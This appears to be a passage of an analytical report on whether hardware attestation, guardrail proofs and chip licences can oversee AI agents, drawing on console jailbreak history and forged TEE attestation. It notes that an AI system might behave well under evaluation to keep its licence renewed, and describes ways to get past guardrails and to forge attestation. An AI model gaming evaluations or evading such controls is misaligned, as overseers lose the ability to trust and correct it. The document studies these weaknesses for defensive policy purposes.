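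The measurements can extend to an agent's whole set-up. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a monitor checks an agent's model, its tools and a hash of its system prompt (its standing instructions) before it runs, and refuses to start it if anything differs from the approved version. So far this exists as a simulation, in which the checks are simple comparisons inside one program and produce no signed reports. This monitor would stop an employee who wrote the bank fraud into the agent's standing instructions, but not Tuesday's request, which arrives as an ordinary message to an approved agent. An approver can approve the set-up in advance because it exists before the agent starts, but can't approve hashes of requests that customers and employees haven't written yet.

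### Following the route through the code

A report made when software loads can also miss problems that begin later. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz et al., 2026), from researchers at Nvidia and two British universities, checks programs as they run. It first maps the permitted routes through a program's code, including the points where the main processor hands work to the GPU. During a run, it logs the route the program takes and which GPU program starts at each handover. A verifier then compares the log with the map.

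This technique, called control-flow attestation, can catch an intruder who makes genuine software run its own instructions in the wrong order, which a hash taken at loading would miss. The researchers reproduced a published attack of this kind on a GPU, and WarpGuard detected it.

WarpGuard slows the AI models it monitors. On a small Nvidia computer of the sort used in robots, eight models ran 1.9 to 6.9 times slower when WarpGuard logged each function that the GPU entered, and 15.5 to 120 times slower when it logged every block of code. With every block logged, the worst-affected model, an object detector, processed about one image every 4.5 seconds, which would be too slow to be useful to a delivery robot on a pavement. The prototype is also incomplete. It collects the main processor's log without checking it, and a person has to compare the GPU launches with the rules.

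Even a fast and complete version would do little to distinguish the honest letter from the fraudulent one. In conventional software, the route through the code often reflects a decision, such as whether to approve a payment. A neural network mostly carries out long series of multiplications, and runs much the same instructions whatever the request. The difference between the two letters is in the numbers being multiplied, which WarpGuard does not log. Lindenmeier and colleagues exclude attacks that change only the data inside the GPU.

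### Proving that a filter ran

A guardrail is a program that checks an AI system's requests, responses or actions and blocks those it classes as unsafe. A guardrail examines content, so proof that it ran is closer to evidence of how the system behaves than a hash of the model is. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) designed such a proof in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. It is meant for people who use somebody else's agent online and cannot tell whether the developer runs the guardrail it advertises.

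1. The developer loads an open-source program that contains the guardrail into a trusted execution environment, which hashes it.
2. That program then loads the developer's private agent and passes its inputs and outputs through the guardrail.
3. For each response, the trusted execution environment signs the program's hash together with a hash of the request and the response.
4. The user checks the first hash against the published code and the second against the messages on their screen.

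The user learns from the signed report that the guardrail ran, without seeing how the agent works. Jin and colleagues altered a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed report in 100 and the response in another 100, and verification caught every change. Running inside the trusted execution environment increased waiting time by 34 per cent on average. The computer cost 18.5 times as much, about 19 cents per hour instead of one.

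The AI model, GPT-5.1, ran on a separate service that the agent called over the internet. The proof can therefore show which service the agent called, but users must decide for themselves whether to trust it.

The guardrail can also be wrong. Jin and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta, which caught 54 per cent of the unsafe content in their test data. Only 59 per cent of the content it flagged was unsafe. Because the guardrail is open source, a dishonest developer can study it and build an agent that gets past it. The researchers therefore warn against advertising their system as proof of safety.

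Even a much better guardrail would let some harmful requests through with a valid proof. The table compares two guardrails on a hypothetical service that receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The first catches 99 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses 0.5 per cent of the rest. The second has the same error rates as Llama Guard 3 had in the test.

| Outcome | Invented guardrail | Llama Guard 3's rates |
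|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 990 | 540 |
| Harmful requests passed with valid proof | 10 | 460 |
| Legitimate requests refused | 4,995 | 109,890 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the test used a mix of toxic and ordinary chat messages and the rates could be quite different for other traffic. Llama Guard 3 is also a fairly small and old filter. But the invented guardrail has the same problem on a smaller scale. It passes 994,015 requests, all with equally valid proofs, and nobody can tell from the proofs which 10 are harmful. It refuses 5,985, of which only about one in six is harmful. A stricter guardrail would pass fewer than 10 harmful requests but refuse more than 4,995 harmless ones.

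The 99 per cent is also an average, and a determined person can try again. If each new wording of a harmful request had an independent 1 per cent chance of passing, someone who tried 100 wordings would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

### Checking actions instead of words

An agent's actions can be easier to check than its text. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu et al., 2026) describes a system for supercomputers that turns an agent's task into a list of permitted files, network addresses, tools and data volumes. The system produces signed evidence of the agent's actions every second and can suspend its job if the agent breaks these limits. In tests, it detected all four kinds of attack the researchers staged, typically within about half a second.

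It also raised no false alarms, but the test had only 42 legitimate actions. A system with the invented guardrail's false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent would also raise none in 42 actions about four times in five. More importantly, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as strong as the list. If the company's agent is allowed to write to customers, both letters are allowed.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes a gate that would work better here. It allows an important action only after an independent source has signed a statement that a relevant fact holds, for example that a licence is valid or that someone has checked a prescription for drug interactions. The company could stop Tuesday's letter by refusing to send any letter containing bank details until its bank confirmed that the account was the company's own.

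The gate works because somebody has replaced the vague question of whether the letter is acceptable with one that a bank can answer. That person must have thought of the question beforehand, and the bank must answer it correctly. The proposal acknowledges that its gate does not ensure a correct answer. The gate verifies that the source signed the statement, "not that the attested fact is true of the world".

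### What a meter can witness

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, separate what hardware can establish from what people have to judge. In their proposed scheme, an AI agent runs on a signed licence for a limited amount of computing, and the people it affects decide at regular intervals whether to renew the licence, by contributing for or against. The amount of computing released is

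*β* = *D* × min(*Γ*, *ρ*)

where *D* is 1 if they renew the licence and 0 if they don't, *Γ* is a ceiling based on earlier safety evaluations, and *ρ* is the amount that the level of support would justify. If the ceiling is 100 hours and there is enough support for 150, the agent gets 100. If the licence is not renewed, it gets none.

A chip can enforce a budget with a meter and a signature check, but only if the budget is in units that hardware can count, such as calculations, tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), running time or tool uses. Chandra and colleagues write that attestation "can only witness metered quantities".

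They therefore split the checking in two. A "hard" verifier uses signed evidence to establish which model ran, how much computing it used, and whether it stayed inside its sandbox and used only permitted tools. A "soft" verifier decides whether anybody was harmed. Hardware cannot do that, so they assign it to something like an audit or a court, with time to challenge findings and a route of appeal. People must still trust somebody's judgement, but the split makes clear where that judgement enters.

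Metering is most useful where harm grows with scale. A budget of a million tokens covers about 2,000 letters of 500 tokens each. If the letters are fraudulent, the budget limits the number of victims but doesn't stop the first 2,000 letters. Metering helps even less when a single short answer could do great damage. Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm from their scheme and say that the safety ceiling must take priority there. They consider the scheme suitable where people can check the outcome, such as whether an electricity grid stayed up. It suits content moderation less well, because people disagree about what counts as harm.

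### When a coarse gate is enough

Defenders of these gates can reply that they are meant only to check that the model people run is the one that passed evaluation, not to judge its conduct. Evaluators could test an AI model thoroughly and sign its hash, and chips could run only models with such a signature. The signature would work like the photograph on a driving licence, which shows only that the person at the wheel is the one who passed the test. Even the examiner doesn't know what that person will do next year, but without the photograph anybody could drive on somebody else's test.

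The argument for checking a model's identity is strong. Without that check, a developer could submit a cautious model for testing and then run a different one. If someone fine-tuned an approved model so that it stopped refusing dangerous requests, its hash would change and the gate would block it. If researchers found a serious flaw after release, the licensing body could stop renewing licences for that version. Proof of evaluation would make the test results harder to fake. Chandra and colleagues likewise point out that deciding who may run an agent, and at what scale, does not require judging harm while the agent is running.

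Even a harmless change to a model alters its hash, so each repaired or compressed version would need new approval, or at least a rule about which changes are acceptable. PAL\*M can prove that someone made a compressed model from an approved one, which would help with documentation, but it does not prove that the two behave alike.

The bigger uncertainty is how much a test reveals about later use. Suppose evaluators send a model 10,000 requests and see no harmful responses. If those requests are a fair sample of real use, the evaluators can be 95 per cent confident that the model responds harmfully to fewer than about 3 requests in 10,000. That limit still allows for up to about 300 harmful responses in a million requests.

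If real use differs from the test, even that limit no longer holds. Suppose 1 per cent of real requests are of a kind that nobody tested, and the model responds harmfully to 5 per cent of those. It would then give 500 harmful responses per million requests, and more tests of the original kind would not reveal them.

There are good reasons to expect a model to behave differently in deployment than under examination, even if its hash stays the same. It may get new tools and standing instructions, and may read documents in which an outsider has hidden instructions. Good behaviour under examination may also be misleading. Chandra and colleagues observe that an agent's record, which people use to predict its behaviour, partly reflects the agent's own strategic performance. A sufficiently capable system might behave well to get its licence renewed.

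Prior testing is therefore most useful for a gate when the system has a narrow job and testers can cover most of the situations it will meet. An object detector in one warehouse fits that description better than a general assistant with access to email and a bank account. Approval for the assistant should probably be more limited and depend on what happens in use. Expiring licences make this possible because the licensing body can review complaints, incidents and audits before each renewal, but it will keep renewing a mistaken approval until somebody notices the error.

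## How long have the locks on game consoles and phones held?

A licensing body can withdraw a mistaken approval only if the machine still checks for approval. No AI chip on the market has such a check, so the best evidence on whether owners could remove one comes from game consoles and phones, whose makers have spent about 25 years trying to stop customers from running unapproved software. Like a check on an AI chip, these locks have to withstand the device's owner, whereas most computer security protects the owner. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) makes this point about the Xbox, drawing on a talk by Tony Chen of Microsoft.

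Getting round such a lock is known as jailbreaking, and the hobbyist programs that people then run are known as homebrew.

### The record

At a hacker conference in 2007, the programmer Michael Steil presented a table of how long locked devices had lasted before they were hacked. He updated it in *Playstation 3 Hacking* (2010). At least half of the 12 devices with a known time were hacked within three months of release. The first five rows below use Steil's times. Most of the other rows draw on Prado's history of console security, *Breaking the console*, and on news reports from 2026. A hypervisor is a layer of software beneath the operating system that limits what the operating system can do.

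| System | Released | Main protections | Time to first public break | What stayed protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | 2001 | Signed start-up code and programs | 4 months | Very little, since games ran with full control of the system |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | The same, plus encrypted memory and a hypervisor | 12 months | Updated consoles, until a hardware attack in 2011 |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | Signed start-up code and programs, a hypervisor, an isolated processor core | About 4 years | The hypervisor, at first |
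| Wii | 2006 | Encrypted start-up code | 1 month | The start-up process, until later tools reached it |
| First iPhone | 2007 | Signed start-up code and programs | 11 days | Not the SIM lock, which fell too |
| Xbox One | 2013 | Separately protected layers with changing keys | 12 years 4 months | Later models |
| Nintendo Switch | 2017 | Signed start-up code | About 1 year | Consoles with a later chip |
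| iPhone X | 2017 | Signed start-up code and programs | Under 2 years for an unpatchable break; patchable ones came sooner | Data behind the passcode; the iPhone XS and later |
| PlayStation 5 | 2020 | Secure boot, encryption, a hypervisor | Just under 6 years for most firmware; sooner for early versions | Consoles with the newest firmware |
| Nintendo Switch 2 | 2025 | Separate system services | 16 months | Copied games still did not run |

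The times depend on what counts as a break. Steil's 2007 table listed one month for the first iPhone, and the 2010 version listed 11 days. The 12 months for the Xbox 360 ends with the first homebrew, which Felix Domke achieved. Domke pointed out in the comments under Steil's article that hackers had already modified the console's disc drive in 2006, which let people play copied games. Steil left this out because the drive was separate from the console's own software. Microsoft might have counted it as a break, since console makers typically sell the machine below cost and earn the money back on games.

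The original Xbox One is the great exception. It went on sale in November 2013, and almost six years later Chen (2019), in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, could still boast that hackers had modified every earlier console for piracy but not this one. (Chen made the same claim for the PlayStation 4, which is hard to square with the published exploits that Prado describes.)

In March 2026 the researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an Xbox One hack called Bliss. *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a description of it as a complete compromise that Microsoft cannot patch. Bliss can run unsigned code at every level and decrypt games and firmware. But Pure Xbox reports that the hack is very difficult to carry out, requires several hardware modifications to each console, and works only on the 2013 model.

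If a partial break counts, the Xbox One held for a little under 11 years rather than 12. In 2024 two developers released an exploit for the Xbox One and its successors that worked through an app from the console's store. Wccftech's *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* reports that it reached only the part of the system where apps run and did not allow piracy. Microsoft patched the flaw and withdrew the app, according to Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024). Even the shorter figure is far longer than any in Steil's table.

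### Why an update repairs some breaks and not others

The first code a device runs, its root of trust, has to be unchangeable so that the owner can't replace it, but this also prevents the manufacturer from fixing mistakes in it. In 2018 Kate Temkin and the ReSwitched team disclosed such a mistake in the original Nintendo Switch. Exploiting it took physical access, a computer and very cheap parts. Nintendo could not correct the millions of consoles it had already sold, because the code was a permanent part of the chip, so it fixed the mistake in a later version of the hardware.

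An attacker can defeat even perfect code by briefly disturbing the chip's power or timing so that it makes an error during a check. Hackers did this to the Xbox 360 in 2011 with cheap equipment, and Microsoft could respond only by changing the hardware of later consoles. Bliss is an attack of the same broad kind. The Xbox One's designers had expected such attacks. They built in random delays, repeated checks and circuits to detect irregularities, according to RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of Gaasedelen's talk. These defenses made the attack much harder and probably account for many of the 12 years the lock held.

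Mistakes in ordinary signed software are the most common problem and the easiest to fix. Nintendo signed a Zelda game for the Wii that could not safely read a malformed save file. A manufacturer can fix such a mistake with an update, but only on devices that install it, and the Xbox 360's rollback protection was at first too weak to stop owners from reinstalling older versions.

Some locks fail because they check the wrong thing. The first PlayStation checked whether a disc was genuine but not the program on it, so people fitted modchips, small circuits that sent the console the signal for a genuine disc. *SoK* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024) traces such attacks to errors in implementation and design. Sony used sound cryptography in the PlayStation 3 but applied it so badly that researchers could recover the signing key.

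These differences would also apply to AI chips. If a licence check in firmware, like the one Petrie proposed in 2024, had a flaw, an update could fix it if the owner had a reason to accept the update. Petrie's later design builds the check into the chip's circuits, which makes it harder to remove, but a mistake there would last as long as the chip.

### Do owners only want to run their own software?

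Steil argued that locks get broken mainly because owners want to run software they choose. In the 2007 table, every break with a known motive began as an attempt to run Linux or homebrew, and piracy was a side effect. The main example was the PlayStation 3, which Sony let owners install Linux on and nobody broke for over three years.

Sony released a slimmer PlayStation 3 without the Linux option in September 2009. In January 2010 George Hotz gained access to the console's hypervisor, but this did not yet produce a working jailbreak. In April Sony removed the Linux option from older consoles too, through an update that owners needed for online play. An Australian company announced a USB device in August that let the console run homebrew and copied games.

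This sequence fits Steil's argument, but it is only one case, and some details weaken it as evidence. The device was a commercial product, and Steil's own 2010 table lists its motive as piracy. One commenter doubted that anyone could have developed it in the four months after April, although a developer who began when the slim model came out would have had 11 months. Another said that Hotz had used the Linux option to find his way in, which would mean that the option helped an attacker as well as keeping hobbyists happy.

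The strongest objection came from a commenter named John, who claimed to have written a console hack for piracy and presented it as something else to avoid trouble. He thought most others had done the same. Domke replied that hobbyists usually make the original break and businesses exploit it afterwards, because nobody wants to pay for research that may find nothing. He accepted that the PlayStation 3 device and the Xbox 360 disc drive were exceptions.

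Neither of them had counted, and people's stated motives are poor evidence when one possible motive is illegal. Hackers also have other motives. KitGuru reports that Gaasedelen seems to have been drawn by the technical challenge. Barker (2026), in *PS5 Jailbreaks Are Escalating at an Unprecedented Pace*, doubts that hackers need much of an incentive at all.

Steil is probably right that a permitted way to run homebrew removes some of the motivation to break a lock. Domke's point about money is less reassuring for AI chips, because somebody who wants to unlock a smuggled cluster may be able to afford many more expensive failures than a hobbyist group can.

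### What the dates leave out

Steil wrote that no popular locked system had escaped being hacked. The word "popular" matters because a weak lock can look strong if nobody tries to break it. The GameCube had rather weak security but lasted 12 months, because hackers were busy with the more powerful Xbox.

AI chips would attract different attackers than consoles do. Few hobbyists own one, so fewer people would try to break the locks at home, but the remaining attackers would have larger budgets. We therefore cannot assume that locks on AI chips would last as long as those on consoles, and they could last for more or less time.

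A bigger problem with the record is that some breaks are kept secret. In September 2026 a hacker known as Jordy reported two PlayStation 5 flaws to the company that handles such reports, and learned that someone else had already reported them. Jordy would not be paid and planned to publish them, according to Parreno's *PS5 Might Have A Real And Dangerous Jailbreak Coming Soon* (2026). At least two people had therefore found the same flaws before either was public. In October another developer demonstrated what seemed to be a deep break of newer PlayStation 5 firmware and kept it private, according to TechSpot's *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreaking is here, with homebrew, modding, and reverse engineering* (2026).

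Even the Switch 2's 16 months may overstate how long its locks held, because *Nintendo Switch 2 Defenses Shattered By First Jailbreak Without A Modchip* (Harper, 2026) leaves open whether an earlier jailbreak used added hardware.

The table therefore gives only an upper limit on how long each lock held. Hobbyists usually want credit and publish what they find. A smuggler who had unlocked AI chips would have good reason to keep quiet, so a long period without a public break would be weaker evidence that the chips' lock had held than it was for the Xbox One.

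### What has slowed attackers down

Microsoft designed the Xbox One on the assumption that only the main chip was safe and that the owner could tamper with anything else, including the memory and the hard drive. It protected each layer of software separately and changed the keys between versions, so breaking one version did not give an attacker the next. Protections can also differ from one device to another, as Apple's update approvals do.

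3mdeb reports that Microsoft aimed only to make hacking its console cost more than the price of ten games, or about $600. Petrie's off-switch has to withstand a project that can spend $100,000 on each chip, about 170 times as much.

Fast updates help when the flaw is in software. VGC's *Sony updates PS5 firmware for the fourth time in six weeks* (2026) reports that Sony released four PlayStation 5 updates between 21 October and 3 December 2026. Sony told owners they needed the third to play *Grand Theft Auto 6*. It had also paid Jordy $50,000 for a vulnerability reported in September. Barker describes a jailbreak that works on versions 7.00 to 13.60. Version 13.60 dates from July, so an owner who wants the jailbreak has to stay on one of those versions and give up newer games such as *Marvel's Wolverine*.

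Some owners accept that trade-off, and hobbyists have been buying up consoles with old firmware. Sony has shipped over 100 million PlayStation 5s, so if only 1 per cent stayed on a vulnerable version, that would be over a million consoles.

Manufacturers also exclude modified consoles from online services. Prado observes that an owner who jailbreaks a PlayStation 4 loses access to the PlayStation Network, so jailbreaking is not worth it for people who like playing online.

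The Xbox One also has an official Developer Mode that lets owners run their own apps. Windows Central's *The original Xbox One has reportedly been jailbroken* reports that parts of the community saw hacking the console as unnecessary for this reason. This supports Steil's argument, although nobody can separate the effect of Developer Mode from that of much better security.

New games, online play and Developer Mode work as incentives because console owners still want something from the manufacturer. The owner of an AI cluster may not want anything more from the chip manufacturer, since a cluster can train models for years without joining an online service. An expiring licence would make owners depend on the manufacturer, and refusing to renew it for chips with old firmware would put more pressure on them than Sony can put on console owners. But refusing renewal has no effect if a flaw lets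 the owner remove the licence check.

A developer mode is also harder to offer on an AI chip than on a console. A console manufacturer can allow homebrew because it does little harm. If an AI chip's licence exists to prevent unapproved training of powerful models, the manufacturer cannot let users do such training in a developer mode. It could allow small jobs on a few chips, as a flexHEG with a lapsed licence might, but this would satisfy only students and hobbyists, not a secret project.

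### How secure are iPhones now?

iPhones have become much harder to break since the first one fell in 11 days. The most serious public failure since then came in September 2019, when a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, a flaw in the Boot ROM of every model from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X. Apple could not patch it. However, an attacker needed to connect the phone to a computer, the effect disappeared at the next restart, and the data behind the owner's passcode stayed encrypted. The iPhone XS and later models did not have the flaw.

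Apple has since put more protection into hardware. Starting with the iPhone 17, released in September 2025, the processor labels areas of memory and blocks a program that uses the wrong label. This targets a large family of bugs in which software reads or writes memory it should not touch, including the two PlayStation 5 flaws that Jordy reported.

In October 2025 Apple raised its highest basic reward to $2 million, 40 times what Sony paid Jordy, for a set of flaws that would let an attacker do what the most advanced commercial spyware does. The size of the reward suggests that a current iPhone is hard to break, but also that Apple expects somebody to manage it. Spyware makers want to keep their methods secret, so the number of public jailbreaks is now a poor measure of a phone's security.

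### Does AI make locks fall sooner?

The Switch 2 is the best-documented case so far. In October 2026 Sammy Hajhamid published a jailbreak made with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. He had connected a Switch and a Switch 2 to the agent so that it could press their buttons, see their screens and restart them after a crash.

Hajhamid's *jailbreaking the switch 2* (2026) gives a more mixed account of Codex's role than TechSpot, which credits the agent with most of the hard work. Hajhamid set Codex the goal of getting its own code to run on the console, and it did not succeed alone. It claimed a partial success in the browser, but not enough to run homebrew. The jailbreak took about two weeks of substantial effort. Codex then added new characters to *Mario Kart World* in a day.

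The Wii's locks held for a month, and the original Switch was jailbroken slightly sooner after release than the Switch 2, without an AI agent. The Switch 2 jailbreak therefore did not set a record, despite the title of Parreno (2026), *Nintendo's Switch 2 Console Has Been Jailbroken In Record Time*. Parreno notes that the jailbreak did not fully compromise the console or let it run copied games.

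The evidence from the PlayStation 5 is weaker. Barker reports that modders used AI tools to install emulators, which let the console run games from other systems, but they did this after the console's locks had been broken. *The Jailbreak Floodgates Are Opening for Sony's Playstation* (Hawking, 2026) calls the wave of jailbreaks only potentially related to AI.

None of this shows that consoles are now being broken sooner after release. But time since release is a poor measure of AI's effect, because agents this capable came out after both consoles. Two weeks is a short time for one person to break a current console, and a better agent would presumably need less help. AI will probably shorten the life of locks that depend on ordinary software having no serious mistakes.

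Locks break less often than people find flaws in them, because many flaws give an attacker no further access. Doolan (2026), in *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit*, reports that the app the jailbreak needed was removed from Nintendo's store, and that an update on 10 November fixed the operating system flaw, 19 days after the jailbreak became public. A modder quoted there says that the app and *Civilization VII* still have flaws, but that an attacker can no longer get from the game into the rest of the console. Such barriers may provide most of a lock's strength, because they mean a single flaw is seldom enough to break it.

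Manufacturers can use the same AI tools as attackers to find mistakes before they sell a device and to repair its software afterwards. They cannot repair its start-up code, because that code is unchangeable. If a chip sold in 2027 were still working in 2036, attackers could use 2036 tools on start-up code that had only been checked with 2027 tools.

### One per cent of consoles, one per cent of chips

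A console maker can tolerate a broken lock if few owners take advantage of it. Suppose the maker sells a million consoles and each owner would normally buy ten games at $60, for a total of $600 million in sales. If 1 per cent of owners break the lock and copy all their games, the maker and its partners lose $6 million, or 1 per cent of those sales. A lock is therefore good enough for the maker if it holds for the first two years and only a few enthusiasts get past it after that.

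Suppose a million AI chips need licences and 1 per cent of them escape the requirement. Those 10,000 chips would match the size of the secret project that Petrie's off-switch is meant to prevent. If one owner has them all, the scheme has failed at its main task, even though it still works on the other 99 per cent.

Hardware work on each device, which keeps most Xbox One owners from using Bliss, would also be a weaker obstacle for a project with the $1 billion budget that Petrie assumes. If unlocking a chip took a technician four hours, 10,000 chips would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 technicians working for a year. At $50 an hour, this labour would cost $2 million, or 0.2 per cent of the budget. The project would also have to pay once for the research needed to find the method.

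The Xbox One offers some hope. Few AI chips will still be worth using for large training runs after 12 years, so a lock that held as long as the Xbox One's would last until most of the danger from the chip had passed. But it would have to hold against a well-funded attacker who keeps any success secret, and console locks have not been tested against such an attacker.

Delivery robots are more like consoles in this respect. If a grocer disables the licence check on one robot, people nearby are less safe, but the manufacturer can still stop the rest of the fleet. The harm grows roughly with the number of broken locks, so a lock that most owners won't bother to break would still prevent most of it. If a single machine could cause a disaster, the relevant figure is the time until someone first breaks the lock, whether or not they announce it.

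## Can remote attestation be trusted when the other side holds the hardware?

If a smuggler secretly unlocks an AI chip, remote attestation should still reveal the altered software. But the verifier has to assume that the attestation key has never left the chip. Anyone with a copy of the key can forge a report, and the verifier's random challenge doesn't prevent this, because the forger can sign the challenge too.

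Whether the key stays in the chip depends partly on where the chip is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an overview by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, points out that chipmakers supply encrypted memory and signed reports of what is running, but no statement of who has the machine or whether anybody has tampered with it. The engineer writes that, until 2025, one could argue that a valid report covered this implicitly.

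### Who guards the building?

Chipmakers offer trusted execution environments in server processors mainly for cloud computing. A hospital that rents a server might worry that a hacker who controls the cloud company's software will read its patients' records. Attestation lets the hospital check that the records go only to the expected program, running in protected memory. The hospital no longer has to trust the company's software, but it still relies on the company to keep attackers from physically reaching the server.

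Cloud data centres are usually well guarded. The Ritual engineer describes Google's as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. The cloud company also has little reason to attack its own machines. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Proof of Cloud* that it would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain.

When attestation is used for oversight, the party under suspicion may own both the machine and the building. The owner can open the machine in private, take as long as necessary and hire experts. The owner may also benefit greatly from a false report, and its security guards keep out people who might notice the tampering.

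### What researchers have forged

Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are the main trusted execution environments in server processors. Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers published at least five ways to get false attestation reports from them accepted. The table lists four, drawn from the Ritual overview, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues), *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) and a Tom's Hardware report.

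| Result | Products | Access and equipment | Outcome | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | Intel SGX, on servers with older (DDR4) memory | Physical access; under $1,000; under 45 minutes | Forged reports passed Intel's checking software | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with current (DDR5) memory | Physical access; under $1,000; about 15 minutes | Forged Intel reports passed with the highest trust rating | Out of scope for both makers |
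| Fabricked, April 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the server's software | Access to protected memory, and forged reports | Firmware updates |
| Root secret, May 2026 | AMD's first processors with SEV-SNP, called EPYC Milan | Control of the server's software | Valid reports for any firmware version | No action thought necessary |

The fifth result, DDRop, is the cheapest of the physical attacks. The equipment costs under $200, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). An attacker's virtual machine could pass as a trusted one on an up-to-date Intel TDX system. The attacker needs brief physical access and control of the server's software, both of which a server's owner normally has.

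These prices are far below what people had assumed. Chuang and colleagues cite earlier work that put a comparable set-up at around $170,000, whereas theirs used second-hand equipment. Petrie's off-switch for AI chips is designed so that defeating it would cost at least a hundred times as much per chip as the TEE.fail equipment did. These teams also put in a lot of expert time, but a well-funded owner could hire experts.

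### What this means for Nvidia's chips

Nvidia's GPU attestation is also vulnerable because it relies on a trusted execution environment in the server's main processor. SecurityWeek quotes the TEE.fail researchers as saying their attack "also breaks GPU attestation". In their demonstration, they passed Nvidia's check by presenting a report from another computer's GPU as their own, while running their work without any protection.

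They did this without extracting a key from the GPU. The GPU's report was genuine, but it was falsely linked to the computer that presented it. A location check in which the GPU itself signs the reply should therefore still show roughly where that GPU is. But it would not show that the same GPU had done a particular piece of work, which a regulator would need to know to enforce a limit on training.

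An attestation report can also lead a customer to trust the wrong machine, even if nobody has stolen a key. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on encrypted connections that include an attestation report. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection. With all seven, a customer could still verify a legitimate server and then send data to a malicious one. The affected systems included Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp.

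### A secret that updates cannot replace

AMD had tried to limit the damage from a leaked key. Each SEV-SNP processor has a permanent secret, the root seed, and derives a different attestation key for each firmware version by hashing the seed repeatedly. In simplified form, the secret for version *v* is

*s*ᵥ = *H*²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ(*root seed*)

where *H* is a hash function and the exponent is the number of times the processor applies it. Version 10 gets the result of 245 rounds and version 11 the result of 244. Someone with version 11's secret can hash it once more to get version 10's, but nobody can practically run a hash backwards. An attacker who breaks version 10 therefore can't sign reports as version 11, and a customer can require version 11.

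This protection fails if the root seed leaks, because anyone who has it can calculate the secrets for every version. Shen and Qin obtained the seed on EPYC Milan with software access alone. According to them, AMD replied on 29 April 2026 that its internal expert saw no need for action, because the attack depended on an earlier vulnerability that AMD had already disclosed. That is a weak reason, because AMD introduced versioned keys so that a flaw in old firmware would not undermine reports from new firmware.

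AMD did issue updates for Fabricked, which also needs only software access. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the updates and the firmware versions that customers should look for in a report. However, an attacker who knows a Milan processor's root seed can forge a report from it that shows the updated version. A regulator could reasonably stop accepting reports from Milan processors, but would then have to tell their honest owners to buy new ones.

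### What the makers say they protect against

A product's threat model is the set of attackers its maker designed it to withstand. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's threat model. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) likewise says the research does not change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot correct the weakness in existing processors with an update, so the weakness will last as long as those processors do.

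The makers sometimes go beyond this policy, but they don't promise owners of affected hardware that they will. In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) announced updates for another flaw that required physical access, although it still placed the flaw outside the threat model.

The policy is defensible for a cloud product. Server processors gave up some of the memory protection in Intel's earlier desktop version, but in return can protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Most cloud customers would probably choose the extra memory, since somebody else guards the server. The Xbox One shows that a stricter design is possible, though a console has much less memory to protect.

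A regulator that accepted these reports from a chip's owner would be relying on the products for protection their makers say they don't provide. If a smuggled cluster passed the check, the makers could fairly reply that they had never promised to stop its owner, and there might be no fix. The regulator would need its own threat model that included the owner as an attacker, and chips that independent laboratories had tested against that model. RAND's 2024 warning about the H100 suggests that Nvidia's current chips would not qualify.

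When TEE.fail became public, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside research. This is only mildly reassuring, because a good forgery passes the same checks as a genuine attestation report.

### How blockchain networks responded

Some blockchain networks had already relied on attestation to let strangers join with their own servers. They accepted any server whose report passed, and trusted its hardware to stop the owner from reading secrets or cheating. WireTap demonstrated its attack against four of these networks. The researchers used a forged report to join the test version of one, Secret Network, and received the master secret behind its encryption.

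WireTap recommended that such networks require further permission to join as a trusted member, instead of admitting anyone with a valid attestation report. According to the Ritual engineer, every network that published a response either had such controls already or added them.

This is probably the most relevant evidence for AI oversight, because the networks had money at stake and a commercial reason to stay open. The sums were also fairly small by AI standards. Chuang and colleagues put Secret's market value at $57 million.

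### Android's leaked keys

Android phones are the largest consumer example of attestation. An app can request proof that the phone runs an approved operating system, and refuse to work without that proof. Barnes and Willden (2019) explain in *Trust but verify attestation with revocation* that manufacturers of devices with Android 8.0 or later had to install a Google-issued attestation key at the factory.

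Many phones share each of these keys. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains that this protects privacy, because a unique key would let apps identify an individual phone. But some manufacturers failed to protect the keys, and copies leaked. Suppose 100,000 phones share a key that leaks. If Google revokes the key, up to 100,000 phones fail the check, though nearly all their owners are innocent. If Google doesn't revoke it, anyone with a copy can make an altered phone look genuine.

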